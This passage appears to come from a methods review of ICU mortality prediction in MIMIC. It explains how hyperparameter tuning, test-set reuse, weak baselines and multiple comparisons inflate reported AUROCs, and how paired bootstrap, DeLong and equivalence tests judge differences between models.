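| Chooses settings on validation patients, then scores the chosen model on untouched test patients | None on average |
| Chooses settings on validation patients and reports the validation score | Too high |
| Chooses the settings, the stopping point or the model on the test patients | Too high |

The MIMIC-III benchmark does not use its test patients for tuning. Neither does *Predicting ICU In-Hospital Mortality Using Adaptive Transformer Layer Fusion* (2025), which stops training when the AUPRC on validation patients stops improving and then scores the model on a separate test set. In *TWICE*, the conventional model that scored best on the validation data had an average AUROC of 0.8329 on that data and 0.8345 on the test data. Any inflation from choosing the model by its validation score was evidently too small to distinguish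 from the ordinary difference between two groups of patients.

### The best of twenty equal settings

Suppose a team tries m settings that are all equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.86. It scores them on a validation set the size of the benchmark's test set, where the Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error (SE) of about 0.012. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the m scores exceeds the true value on average by:

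expected excess = SE × E(m)

E(m) is the average maximum of m draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws it is 1.87, so the excess is 0.022. The team would report an AUROC of about 0.882, although none of its settings has a true AUROC above 0.86.

Real scores are not independent, because every setting faces the same patients. Part of the error is common to all the settings: if the patients happen to be easy to rank, every score rises. That part has no influence on which setting wins. If any two scores have a correlation of ρ, only a share 1 − ρ of the variance is left to decide the winner:

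expected excess = SE × √(1 − ρ) × E(m)

| Settings tried | E(m) | Excess if independent | Excess if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.007 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.039 | 0.012 |

A correlation of 0.9 is realistic. Uddin and colleagues trained five networks with different seeds, and the networks' AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.002 on a test set where a single score has a standard error of about 0.006. This implies a correlation of roughly 0.9. Networks with different settings may be slightly less correlated.

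A team that tries 20 settings and reports its validation score inflates the result by around 0.007, a third of the gap between logistic regression and the best network in the benchmark. The inflation grows slowly with the number of settings and shrinks as the validation set grows. It is also smaller if the settings differ in true quality, because a much better setting is selected regardless of noise.

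### What the experiments found

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured the effect on data whose measurements were unrelated to the class. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 samples in each of two classes and 6,000 random measurements per sample. Any classifier is wrong half the time on such data. They tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the estimated error rate of the best setting, which averaged 37.8% for one kind and 41.7% for the other. For the first kind, the estimate was below 30% in nearly one dataset in five.

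These biases of 8 and 12 percentage points come from only 40 samples. An error rate measured on 40 cases has a standard error of about 8 points, so the larger bias is roughly 1.5 standard errors. On a validation set where AUROC has a standard error of 0.012, a bias of 1.5 standard errors would be 0.018.

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) compared two ways of tuning a flexible classifier with only two settings, using 13 public datasets. Cawley and Talbot chose the settings either once, on all the data, before running ten-fold cross-validation, or afresh within each fold. Choosing once made the error rate look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest bias was on a breast cancer dataset with 277 cases, where three competing algorithms differed by only 0.22 points in a fair test.

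Cawley and Talbot also showed that such a bias can make one algorithm look better than others that perform about equally well. The three algorithms were practically tied across the 13 datasets. When they evaluated one of the algorithms with a popular shortcut, which tunes on the first five of 100 data splits and reuses the result for the rest, it scored significantly better than the other two. The shortcut raised scores most for the methods whose tuning was least reliable.

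An untouched test set prevents an inflated score, but the team may still choose a poor setting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs to see how often the search moved to a setting that scored better on validation data but performed worse on new data than an earlier one. Among runs where tuning brought a noticeable gain at some point, about 60% had no such loss. In about 10%, the final setting performed worse on new data than the default or the first one tried.

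For one collection, Schneider and colleagues also modelled the gap between validation and test scores after 500 settings were tried. The table sums their AUROC estimates for XGBoost, a widely used gradient boosting program.

| Cases available for tuning | Validation method | Estimated gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | One 20% validation set | 0.063 |
| 500 | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.043 |
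| 5,000 | One 20% validation set | 0.038 |
| 5,000 | Five-fold cross-validation | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 0.009 |

These figures are rough because the model assumes that each factor adds a fixed amount regardless of the others. The benchmark has 17,903 development stays, so its gap should be even smaller. But in a study of 500 patients at one hospital, reporting a validation score as a test score could inflate the result by more than the whole difference between the benchmark's learned models.

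### Nested cross-validation

A small study often can't spare a separate test set. Nested cross-validation lets it tune and test on the same patients without letting a patient influence the settings of the model that he or she tests. With five folds at each level, it works like this:

1. Divide the patients into five outer parts and set one aside.
2. Divide the patients in the other four parts into five inner parts.
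3. For every candidate setting, run ordinary cross-validation on the inner parts and average the scores.
4. Take the setting with the best average and train a model with it on all the patients in the four outer parts.
5. Score this model on the outer part from step 1.
6. Repeat steps 1 to 5 with each outer part in turn and average the five outer scores.

The winning setting may differ from one outer part to the next, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including tuning, rather than any single setting. To get a model that a hospital could install, the team tunes once more by ordinary cross-validation on all the patients, then trains with the winning setting.

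As in the refit bootstrap, the team has to choose the predictors again in each pass of the loop. Varma and Simon cite earlier studies in which teams chose the predictors on all the data first and got error rates near zero on data with no signal.

When Varma and Simon applied nested cross-validation to their random data, the average error estimate for the first classifier was 54.2%, slightly above the true 50%. They attribute the difference to training on 39 samples instead of 40, but that can't be the full explanation, because a classifier's true error on pure noise is 50% regardless of sample size. A likelier cause is class balance. Removing one sample from a set with 20 in each class leaves that sample's class in the minority, which biases the classifier towards the wrong answer. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* repeated this kind of experiment at different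 sample sizes. Nested cross-validation and a plain train/test split both gave chance-level results at every size, while ordinary cross-validation was too optimistic in small samples.

*Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* reports that the statistician Stone described nested cross-validation before it had that name. Cawley and Talbot date Stone's paper to 1974. The method probably stayed rare because it takes more computation. With 20 settings, ordinary five-fold cross-validation trains 100 models, and the nested version trains 505.

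### Does nesting matter on MIMIC-III?

Wilimitis and Walsh compared nested cross-validation with the ordinary kinds on their 41,121 MIMIC-III hospital visits. They tuned the type and strength of the penalty in a logistic regression. In the ordinary versions, they deliberately reported the best setting's score on the same folds they had used to select it.

| Score, five folds | Nested | Not nested |
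|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.814 | 0.818–0.821 |
| AUPRC | 0.369 | 0.371–0.372 |

The nested scores are slightly lower, as expected if nesting removes some optimism. But when Wilimitis and Walsh cross-validated on 32,897 visits and checked the results against the other 8,224, every method slightly underestimated the score on the held-out visits. Nested and repeated cross-validation were the furthest off, and ordinary cross-validation was the closest. Over ten different held-out sets, nested cross-validation gave the largest overestimate.

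Wilimitis and Walsh write that they demonstrated a reduction in optimistic bias, but their mortality results show no optimism on average. Their experiment was very unlikely to detect any. Even with 20 settings, the formula above predicts an excess of only about 0.002 in AUROC for a cross-validation with about 3,450 deaths. The single held-out set used to estimate true performance had about 860 deaths, which gives a 95% interval of about ±0.015, seven times the predicted excess.

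The model was also simple. Changing the penalty on ten predictors barely alters the ranking of patients, so the candidate scores probably correlate at well over 0.9. Wilimitis and Walsh acknowledge that their sample was large and that they chose among few settings. They found that the computing time for nesting grew with the square of the number of folds, and concluded that nesting was not worth the trouble in their case. They still recommend nesting when a study has many predictors for its number of patients or compares many algorithms and settings, which is true of a good share of clinical papers.

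### Choosing on the test set

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) studied how much harm this practice does. They trained 36,000 models on two image tasks and three language tasks. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets and tried 30 random hyperparameter settings. They then compared the test accuracy of the setting that scored best on the validation set with that of the setting that scored best on the test set.

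Tuning on the test set raised accuracy by 0.08 to 2.81 percentage points. The gains were smallest on an image task with 60,000 examples and largest on a language task with 2,767, as the formula predicts. In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and task, the gain was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test set, the ranking of the models hardly changed.

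The comparison with run-to-run variation is less reassuring than it sounds, because tuning on the test set only raises a model's score, while ordinary variation can also lower it. On the smallest language task, BERT scored 0.5 points below ALBERT when both were tuned properly. Tuning only BERT on the test set added 1.75 points to its score and moved it past two competitors. Across all five tasks, 18 of the 40 models rose in the ranking when they were the only one tuned on the test set.

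An ICU paper can easily create the same imbalance. If a team uses test AUROC to decide when to stop training, then compares its model with scores copied from papers that didn't, the new model has an unfair advantage. Fregonara and colleagues also tested only random search, in which earlier results don't influence later choices. They note that a person who adjusts the model after studying the test scores could overfit more.

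### Baselines that nobody worked on

A comparison can be unfair even if every score in it is accurate. If a team tries hundreds of versions of its new network but runs logistic regression once with the default settings, the difference between their test scores partly reflects the network's extra tuning. *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) describes this as part of the "Continental Breakfast Included" effect and advises researchers to tune traditional methods as thoroughly as deep ones. Johnson and colleagues' untuned models matched or beat most published AUROCs, which suggests that many ICU baselines were weak.

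Some recent studies try to balance tuning effort across models. *Partial VOROS* (2025) predicts mortality in MIMIC-IV and eICU and gives logistic regression a larger grid of settings, so that each model type gets about the same computing time. *FoMoH* (2025), which evaluates large pretrained models of health records, publishes the search ranges for those models and for the LightGBM baseline.

Pollet and McDermott (2026), in *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI*, rebuilt 12 published models. They assigned one AI coding agent to each model, with the same template, checks and human review, so that none got special attention. They trained all 12 on tasks from MIMIC-IV and NWICU, another American intensive care database. One was Johnson and colleagues' gradient boosting model, which uses a small set of selected measurements. Another also used gradient boosting (XGBoost),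 but with nearly six million inputs that summarize every code in the MIMIC-IV records over many time windows.

The table shows how much a gradient boosting baseline's score changed in three studies when a team put more work into the model's settings or inputs.

| Study | Change to the baseline | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues, death in hospital | Fixed settings or settings tuned on validation data | Differs by 0.001 to 0.002 |
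| *TWICE*, average of 19 tasks | Smallest set of variables → full set | 0.771 → 0.835 |
| Pollet and McDermott, average of 10 clinical tasks in MIMIC-IV | Selected inputs → millions of inputs | 0.805 → 0.860 |

Changing the settings made almost no difference to the score, far less than changing the inputs. *A Domain-Structured Ensemble Framework for Perioperative Outcome Prediction* (2026), which uses surgical patients' records, fits this pattern. Its tuned XGBoost models scored only 0.827 and 0.839, below the 0.849 of a different gradient boosting program in the baseline comparison. Most of the *TWICE* baselines also kept their default settings, which apparently did little harm to the best of them.

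The inputs given to a baseline can decide which model scores higher. The *TWICE* network led the strongest baseline, a LightGBM model, by only about 0.002. Its lead would have been about 0.065 if the LightGBM model had used the smallest set of variables. In Pollet and McDermott's MIMIC-IV tasks, the best neural network averaged 0.833, which was 0.028 above the gradient boosting model with selected inputs and 0.027 below the one with millions of inputs. A paper could have reported either comparison as a fair test of neural networks against gradient boosting.

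None of the ten clinical tasks is death in intensive care, though the wide model also came first at predicting death within a day (0.980, against 0.974 for the best network). Pollet and McDermott did not repeat the training with other seeds, and they warn that their versions of other teams' models may contain errors. The wide model is also slow. It took about 28 hours per task on a set of MIMIC-IV tasks, compared with two hours for the network that ranked second in most of their comparisons and 11 seconds for the model with selected inputs. Wide inputs don't help every method, and logistic regression averaged only 0.689 with them.

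*Stronger Baseline Models* (2024) reports a COVID-19 mortality example from outside intensive care databases, in which a carefully built baseline beat both the original paper's baseline and its proposed deep learning model.

These studies suggest that under-tuning, the usual complaint about baselines, is a smaller concern for gradient boosting on ICU records than whether the baseline received the same information as the new model, in a form it could use. The studies mostly cover gradient boosting, which tends to work well with default settings. They provide little evidence on neural baselines, whose settings may matter more.

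### One test set for a whole field

When many teams use the same public test set, each team reads the earlier papers and builds on the ideas that scored well. The field as a whole gradually tunes on the test set, even if every team uses it properly. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) explains that this adaptive reuse can easily lead to overfitting, and presents an algorithm that limits what each query reveals about the test data.

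In contests on the website Kaggle, contestants see their scores on one test set many times, while the organizers keep a second set for the final ranking. A systematic study of over a hundred of these contests found little overfitting, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) and *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) both report. Earlier, less systematic evidence had seemed to confirm the danger, with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointing out that the two scores often differed markedly.

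Image recognition gave a similar result. Researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which the field had used for years. Accuracy fell by up to 15%, but mostly because the new images were slightly different. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that the models that did better on the old images also did better on the new ones. It suggests that reuse did so little damage partly because the models resemble one another. This similarity has the same effect as the correlation in the formula for the best of m settings.

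The MIMIC-III benchmark may be more prone than ImageNet to overfitting from test set reuse. ImageNet's test set has 50,000 images, while the benchmark's mortality score depends on 374 deaths. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers, and a mortality model has only two. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) observes that researchers have full access to the test data of many benchmarks, and anyone who has signed the data use agreement has that access to MIMIC-III.

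One explanation for the good record of public test sets is that researchers respond only to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little about the test cases. Allouah and Duchi proved that this protection can weaken rapidly as criteria are added, because a submission can then be best in more ways and more submissions reveal something about the test cases. They demonstrated this with deliberate attacks on four benchmarks for language models. The problem could also affect the ICU benchmark, which has four tasks, each with its own metrics. But the attacks used thousands of submissions designed to exploit the feedback, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in normal research.

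The best evidence about the benchmark itself is indirect. *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (Bellamy, Beam and Celi, 2020) reviewed the papers that used the benchmark and found little meaningful progress in three years on any of the four tasks. If the field had heavily overfitted the test set, scores should have climbed. According to Pollet and McDermott, the review also found that only a small fraction of the studies citing such benchmarks had setups similar enough to compare directly, so the test set was probably reused less than its citations suggest.

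Some inflation is still likely. If 100 equally good models were compared on the mortality task, and their scores had a correlation of 0.9, the highest score would be about 0.010 too high. Testing the models on new patients could show whether their scores are inflated, and MIMIC-IV includes patients admitted to the same hospital after MIMIC-III ended in 2012. Treatment and record-keeping have changed since then, so lower scores alone would not prove overfitting. A change in the models' ranking would be stronger evidence, provided the new test set had enough deaths to rank them reliably.

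## When is a difference between two models more than chance?

A team can rank two models reliably with fewer deaths in the test set if it tests both models on the same patients. An easy or difficult set of patients affects both scores, so its effect largely cancels out when the team subtracts one score from the other. The paired bootstrap works like the test-set bootstrap, except that the team scores both finished models on each redrawn list of cases and keeps the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero, researchers call the difference statistically significant.

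The table uses the six invented patients from the first worked example, of whom A and C died. Model 1 makes one mistake, ranking survivor B above C. Model 2 makes the same mistake and also ranks survivor D above C.

| Cases | Model 1 AUROC | Model 2 AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original six | 0.875 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| A, B, B, C, D, F | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| A, A, C, D, E, F | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.111 |
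| A, B, C, C, E, F | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.000 |

Over the three redraws, each model's score varies by about 0.25, but the difference between the two scores varies by only half as much. The mistake with patient B moves both scores together, so it has little effect on the difference.

### How much pairing helps

If the two scores have standard errors SE₁ and SE₂ and a correlation of ρ, the standard error of their difference is:

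√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ × SE₁ × SE₂)

On a test set the size of the MIMIC-III benchmark's, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.012 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. If two models are tested on the same patients and their AUROCs have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.0054. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the smallest difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level, about 0.011. If the models are tested on separate groups of patients, the correlation is zero and the difference has to be about three times as large.

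| How the two models are compared | Smallest clear gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same test set, correlation 0.9 | 0.011 |
| Same test set, correlation 0.8 | 0.015 |
| Two separate test sets of that size | 0.033 |
| Waiting until the two 95% intervals no longer overlap | 0.047 |

To detect a gap of 0.011 without pairing, each of the two separate test sets would need ten times as many patients.

### Overlapping intervals don't settle it

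Two models can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, though many readers take overlap to mean that the models are about equally good. This is true even for separate groups. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* gives the example of the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap although a proper test finds a significant difference (P = 0.03). In simulations for separate groups, *Contrasting Diversity Values* found that checking 84% intervals for overlap, rather than 95% ones, agrees most closely with a test at the 5% level. For two models on the same patients with a correlation of 0.9, the equivalent would be 34% intervals, which papers don't report.

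Uddin and colleagues compared their main network with gradient boosting on an internal test set of 3,038 stays, with 399 deaths. The network had an AUROC of 0.878 (95% interval 0.862 to 0.894) and gradient boosting had 0.890 (0.874 to 0.904). Each interval contains the other model's score, but the paired difference, network minus gradient boosting, was −0.011 (−0.018 to −0.005), so gradient boosting was clearly better on these patients. The widths of the three intervals imply a correlation of about 0.9 between the two models' AUROC estimates.

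The same network beat logistic regression by 0.009 on the same patients, but the interval for that difference included zero (−0.001 to 0.020). This interval is much wider than the previous one because the correlation between the two models was only about 0.8. When two models make different mistakes, it takes a larger gap or more patients to show that the difference is more than chance.

### The DeLong test

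A team can also test the difference between two AUROCs with the DeLong method, which uses each patient's share of correctly ranked pairs. For the paired test, the team subtracts one model's share from the other's for each patient, then calculates the variance of the AUROC difference from these values in the same way as for a single AUROC. Dividing the AUROC difference by its standard error gives z, and a value beyond ±1.96 counts as significant.

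For the six invented patients, the standard error of the gap between the two models is 0.18, about half of what it would be if each model were tested on a separate group of patients (0.34). The gap of 0.125 therefore has a z of only 0.7. A small z is unsurprising with only two deaths.

Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011) describe *pROC*, a program that offers both the DeLong test and a bootstrap test, and report that the two agree very well. The DeLong test is faster but works only for the full AUROC, so *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (2026) uses it for the AUROC and a paired bootstrap for the AUPRC.

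The test assumes that two finished models are compared on the same patients, none of whom were used to train either model. Chen, Samuelson and colleagues (2013), in *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers*, simulated pairs of equally good models under these conditions. The test wrongly detected a difference close to the intended 5% of the time, even with 50 cases in each class. Earlier papers had reported that the test was far too conservative, but they had applied it to the training data.

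Neither test accounts for how much results vary when a model is retrained. *Training-Time Optical Priors for Wireless Capsule Endoscopy Classification* (2026) compared two versions of an image classifier over six seeds. The combined DeLong test gave a highly significant z of −8.2, but the interval for the average difference across seeds was −0.005 to +0.032, which includes zero.

### The benchmark's 95% rule

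Harutyunyan and colleagues used a paired bootstrap to compare the models in their benchmark. They call one model significantly better than another if it performs better on more than 95% of the resampled test sets. This is roughly a one-sided test at the 5% level, which is more lenient than the usual two-sided test at that level.

The rule is one-sided, so if two models are equally good, each has about a 5% chance of being judged better, and one of them is judged better about 10% of the time. The rule also does not adjust for the number of comparisons. Seven learned models form 21 pairs, so if all seven were equally good, the rule would find about two "significant" differences on average. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. The table shows the difference each rule requires, again with standard errors of 0.012 and a correlation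 of 0.9.

| Rule | Redraws the better model must win | Smallest clear gap in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 95% | 0.009 |
| Two-sided | 97.5% | 0.011 |
| Two-sided, corrected for 21 pairs | 99.9% | 0.016 |

Even under the lenient rule, only three of the six LSTMs were significantly better than logistic regression at predicting mortality. They are probably the three that led by 0.013 to 0.022, since the others led by 0.008 or less. The multitask channel-wise LSTM was also significantly better than its single-task version under this rule, but that gap was 0.008 and probably wouldn't be significant under either of the stricter rules.

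Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute the lack of significance in most of their mortality comparisons to the small test set, and the arithmetic supports this explanation. If one model is truly better by 0.005, a two-sided test with 374 deaths will detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take around 3,400 deaths, more than the 2,797 in the whole mortality cohort. Only observed gaps above 0.011 are significant, so when the test does detect the better model, the published gap is more than twice the true one.

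The team contrasts this with the two hourly tasks, where many differences were significant because the test sets were far larger. That contrast is probably exaggerated, because the team seems to have resampled individual hours as if each came from a different patient.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Practice still varies. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) still counts wins, but uses a two-sided threshold and a Bonferroni correction. Its 1,000 redraws are rather few for a threshold this strict. If the best model were compared with six others, for example, the verdict would depend on whether it lost four redraws or five. The paper also labels every model that it can't distinguish from the winner "significantly best", which is backwards, because a model can get that label just by having a noisy score.

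*Are machine learning models superior to logistic regression models*, a study of deaths after hip fracture surgery, compares pairs of models with DeLong tests without correcting for multiple tests, and cautions readers to interpret the results with that in mind. The program by Robin and colleagues doesn't apply a correction either, so users have to apply one separately.

Holm's method is less strict than Bonferroni's but gives the same protection. With twelve comparisons, it tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/12, the next against 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it for twelve secondary comparisons in *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*. In one, a language model's AUROC was 0.014 higher than a simple text classifier's, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.025, which excludes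 zero. After Holm's correction the p-value was 0.059, so they did not count the difference as significant.

### Showing that two models are equally good

Two models may differ even when a test finds no significant difference, because the test set may be too small to detect it. To claim that the models are equivalent, a team has to choose a margin, the largest difference it considers unimportant, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin in either direction.

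Uddin and colleagues used a margin of ±0.01 in AUROC. Their network represents an ICU stay as a graph, with a central node for the stay, a node for each vital sign or laboratory test, and a link for each measurement. They compared a version that learns separate weights for each type of link with one that uses the same weights for all links. An earlier version of the study had concluded that separate weights help, but its network had no direct information about which variable each node represented. The advantage disappeared once the team gave each variable its own learned code and scaling.

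Zhan and colleagues used a margin of ±0.03 for a different problem, predicting which cancer patients will die within 90 days of leaving the hospital. They gave the language model Qwen3-8B each patient's discharge summary from MIMIC-IV, preceded by the summaries and outcomes of five other patients. They mainly compared using five similar patients with using five random ones. The test set had 5,666 records from 11 types of cancer, with 912 deaths. They ran a paired bootstrap within each cancer type and combined the results.

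| Comparison | Test data | Difference in AUROC (95% interval) | Whole interval inside the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate minus shared weights | MIMIC-IV, internal | −0.001 (−0.005 to 0.003) | Yes (±0.01) |
| Separate minus shared weights | MIMIC-IV, 2017–2019 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.002) | Yes (±0.01) |
| Separate minus shared weights | MIMIC-IV, 2020–2022 | 0.000 (−0.003 to 0.002) | Yes (±0.01) |
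| Separate minus shared weights | eICU | +0.003 (0.001 to 0.005) | Yes (±0.01) |
| Similar minus random patients | 11 cancer types | +0.006 (−0.006 to 0.018) | Yes (±0.03) |
| Similar minus random patients, stronger search method | 11 cancer types | +0.021 (0.010 to 0.033) | No (±0.03) |

In eICU, the difference between the two networks is statistically significant, but the networks still count as equivalent because the difference is too small to matter to the team. The test can detect such a small difference because the data include 54,696 stays.

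Uddin and colleagues chose their margin after the analysis, which could have let them pick one that fit their results, but any margin above 0.005 would have given the same four answers. Variation in training, which the team reports separately, is a bigger concern. In eICU, the standard deviation over five seeds was 0.009 for one version and 0.010 for the other, which alone makes the average difference uncertain by roughly ±0.015. The eICU result therefore applies to the ten networks the team trained and doesn't establish that the two designs are equivalent there. Results varied much less between seeds in the later MIMIC-IV periods, so the claim of equivalence is safer for those periods.

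Zhan and colleagues fixed their margin before using the test set, although they had already seen development results for three of the cancers. The margin is generous. With a margin of ±0.01, their main result would have been inconclusive, because the interval reaches 0.018. They also treat it as an important finding that the AUROC was 0.034 lower with similar patients than with the discharge summary alone (interval for the difference −0.045 to −0.024).

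The paper's title refers to another result, which depends on the metric. Adding the similar patients lowered the AUROC but raised accuracy from 75.1% to 82.8%. The model had been predicting death for 36% of patients when only 16% died, and adding these patients made it predict death less often. Predicting survival for everyone would have been 83.6% accurate.

### How many claims of superiority hold up?

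*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined 347 papers from MICCAI 2023, a leading medical imaging conference. More than 80% claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the papers on classifying images and 10% of those on outlining organs or tumours used a significance test.

For the 174 papers with enough detail, the team estimated the probability that the second-ranked method was really as good as the first or better. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and above 30% in 58% and 25%, respectively. The typical lead was 0.01. The typical classification paper had a test set of 500 images and would have needed at least eight times as many to support a lead of 0.01 in accuracy.

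These percentages are probably too high for classification. The calculation depends on how often both methods classify the same image correctly. Papers don't report this, so the team assumed 67%, the median from its own experiments, or the nearest possible value when 67% was impossible. For two methods that are each more than about 84% accurate, this implies that they never misclassify the same image, which is very unlikely. For example, if two methods have accuracies of 90% and 89% on 500 images, the probability of a false claim is about 31% under that assumption, but about 16% if both methods misclassify the same 8% of images. That is still well above 5%, so the main conclusion holds.

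In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of 1,875 studies comparing models in high-impact journals gave no clear test or interval. Of the 210 studies they examined that applied a test to cross-validation results, 97% treated the folds as independent. In simulations with two equally good models, the usual tests gave a false positive about 19% of the time after one round of ten-fold cross-validation and 77% of the time after 30 rounds. The DeLong test did no better on such data, with false-positive rates of 21% and 77% on one of the datasets.

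Some ICU studies rank models by their average score over many tasks, but a higher average may not mean a consistent lead across those tasks. *Position* (Oh, 2026) checked ten public leaderboards from other areas of machine learning. In more than half of the comparisons between top models, the model with the better average failed at least one of three checks: its lead was tiny compared with the variation between tasks, it won on 60% of the tasks or fewer, or removing up to a fifth of the tasks could reverse the order.

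None of these reviews retested the original models, so they show how often a claim lacks support, not how often it is false. They also don't cover ICU mortality specifically, though studies there also often report a lead of 0.01 based on a few hundred deaths.

### What a clear gain of 0.005 means for care

Even if a very large test showed beyond doubt that a new model's AUROC was 0.865 and the old one's was 0.860, the practical difference would be small. Out of every 1,000 random pairs of a patient who died and a survivor, the new model would give the patient who died the higher risk score in about five more pairs. If staff flagged the riskiest tenth of the benchmark's 3,236 test stays, they would catch about 173 of the 374 deaths with the old model and about 176 with the new one, assuming the scores of patients who died and of survivors follow bell curves of equal width.

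Whether three more deaths found are worth anything depends on what staff do with a warning and what a false alarm costs. Net benefit puts the two on one scale. *Admission photoplethysmography-based mortality prediction in hospitalized Ugandan children* gives the usual formula, where N is the number of patients and p is the risk above which staff would act:

net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p/(1 − p)

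Flagging a tenth of the patients here means acting on a predicted risk of about one third or higher, so the harm of a false alarm counts as half the benefit of a correct warning. The new model's net benefit is about 0.0015 higher, which is equivalent, for every 1,000 patients, to correctly flagging 1.5 more who die, with no extra false alarms.

Even a somewhat larger gap can make no visible difference in practice. Uddin and colleagues found nearly identical net benefit for their network and gradient boosting within MIMIC-IV at every threshold from 5% to 50%, although single networks trailed gradient boosting by 0.007 to 0.011 in AUROC. They calculated net benefit from the averaged predictions of five models, which may have helped the network. Calibration can matter more than such a gap, because staff act on the predicted risk, not the ranking. The review *Beyond AUC* advises against using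 a model that is poorly calibrated and has no net benefit, even if its AUROC is high.

A small gain doesn't prove that a new measurement is useless. *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis* points out that even a predictor with a real effect may barely raise the AUROC when the existing model is already good. A new blood test could raise the AUROC by 0.005 and still change the predicted risk considerably for a few patients. To find out whether the new predictions help those patients, a hospital would have to study what staff do differently with them and whether more patients survive.

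## Which published ICU mortality scores can be compared?

A paired test needs both models' predictions for the same patients, but a reader comparing two papers usually has only their scores. The scores are comparable if both teams predicted the same outcome at the same moment for similar patients, and if neither gained an advantage from how it ran the test. The four papers below report AUROCs from 0.578 to 0.891 for "mortality" in MIMIC, and most pairs of them fail at least one of these conditions.

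Two of the four papers add clinical notes to the 17 variables of the MIMIC-III benchmark. *Clinical Utility of the Automatic Phenotype Annotation in Unstructured Clinical Notes* (Zhang, Bolanos and colleagues, 2021) uses a language model to find symptoms and diagnoses in the notes. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (Bakumenko, Hoelscher and Smith, 2025) trains a transformer to read the notes directly. Jang and colleagues pretrained a large network, PULSE-ICU, on MIMIC-IV. *PyHealth 2.0* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for building clinical models and tests the models that come with it.

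| | Benchmark | Zhang | Bakumenko | Jang | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-III | MIMIC-IV | MIMIC-III |
| Outcome | Death in hospital | Death in hospital | Death in hospital | Death in hospital | Death in the next admission |
| Cohort | Benchmark rules | Benchmark stays with notes | Benchmark stays with notes in the first 48 hours | Stays of 24 hours or more | Patients with two or more admissions |
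| Data window | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours | One admission |
| Test cases (deaths) | 3,236 (374) | 2,453 (283) | 2,448 (about 267) | About 11,500 per fold (10%) | Not stated (10.3%) |
| Split | Fixed, by patient | Benchmark's | Benchmark's | Five folds, grouping not stated | Not stated |
| Tuning | On validation patients | Fixed settings, choice not explained | Final combination apparently chosen on test patients | Stopping point chosen on validation data | None |
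| Uncertainty | 95% test-set bootstrap | 95% test-set bootstrap | 95% test-set bootstrap | SD over folds | None |
| Best AUROC | 0.870 | 0.845 | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.578 |
| AUPRC of that model | 0.533 | 0.464 | 0.565 | 0.550 | 0.138 |

Two of the entries are calculated from other figures. Bakumenko and colleagues give a death rate of about 11%, and the count is calculated from the rates they report for three groups of test patients. The 10.3% death rate for Wu and colleagues is calculated from the results of five models that predicted survival for every patient and were correct for 89.7% of them.

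| AUROCs | Comparable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, LSTM with notes (0.845) and without (0.826) | Yes | Same team and test patients |
| Bakumenko (0.891) and Zhang (0.845) | Roughly | Similar test patients, but the LSTMs already differed without notes |
| Bakumenko (0.891) and the benchmark's best (0.870) | Not directly | A quarter of the test stays are missing |
| Jang (0.880) and XGBoost (0.886), MIMIC-IV | No | Score copied from earlier work |
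| Jang (0.927) and a YAIB transformer (0.849), HiRID | No | 31,517 stays against 12,859 |
| Jang (0.857) and the best earlier network (0.860), PhysioNet 2012 | Loosely | Same public data, but a copied score and possibly different splits |
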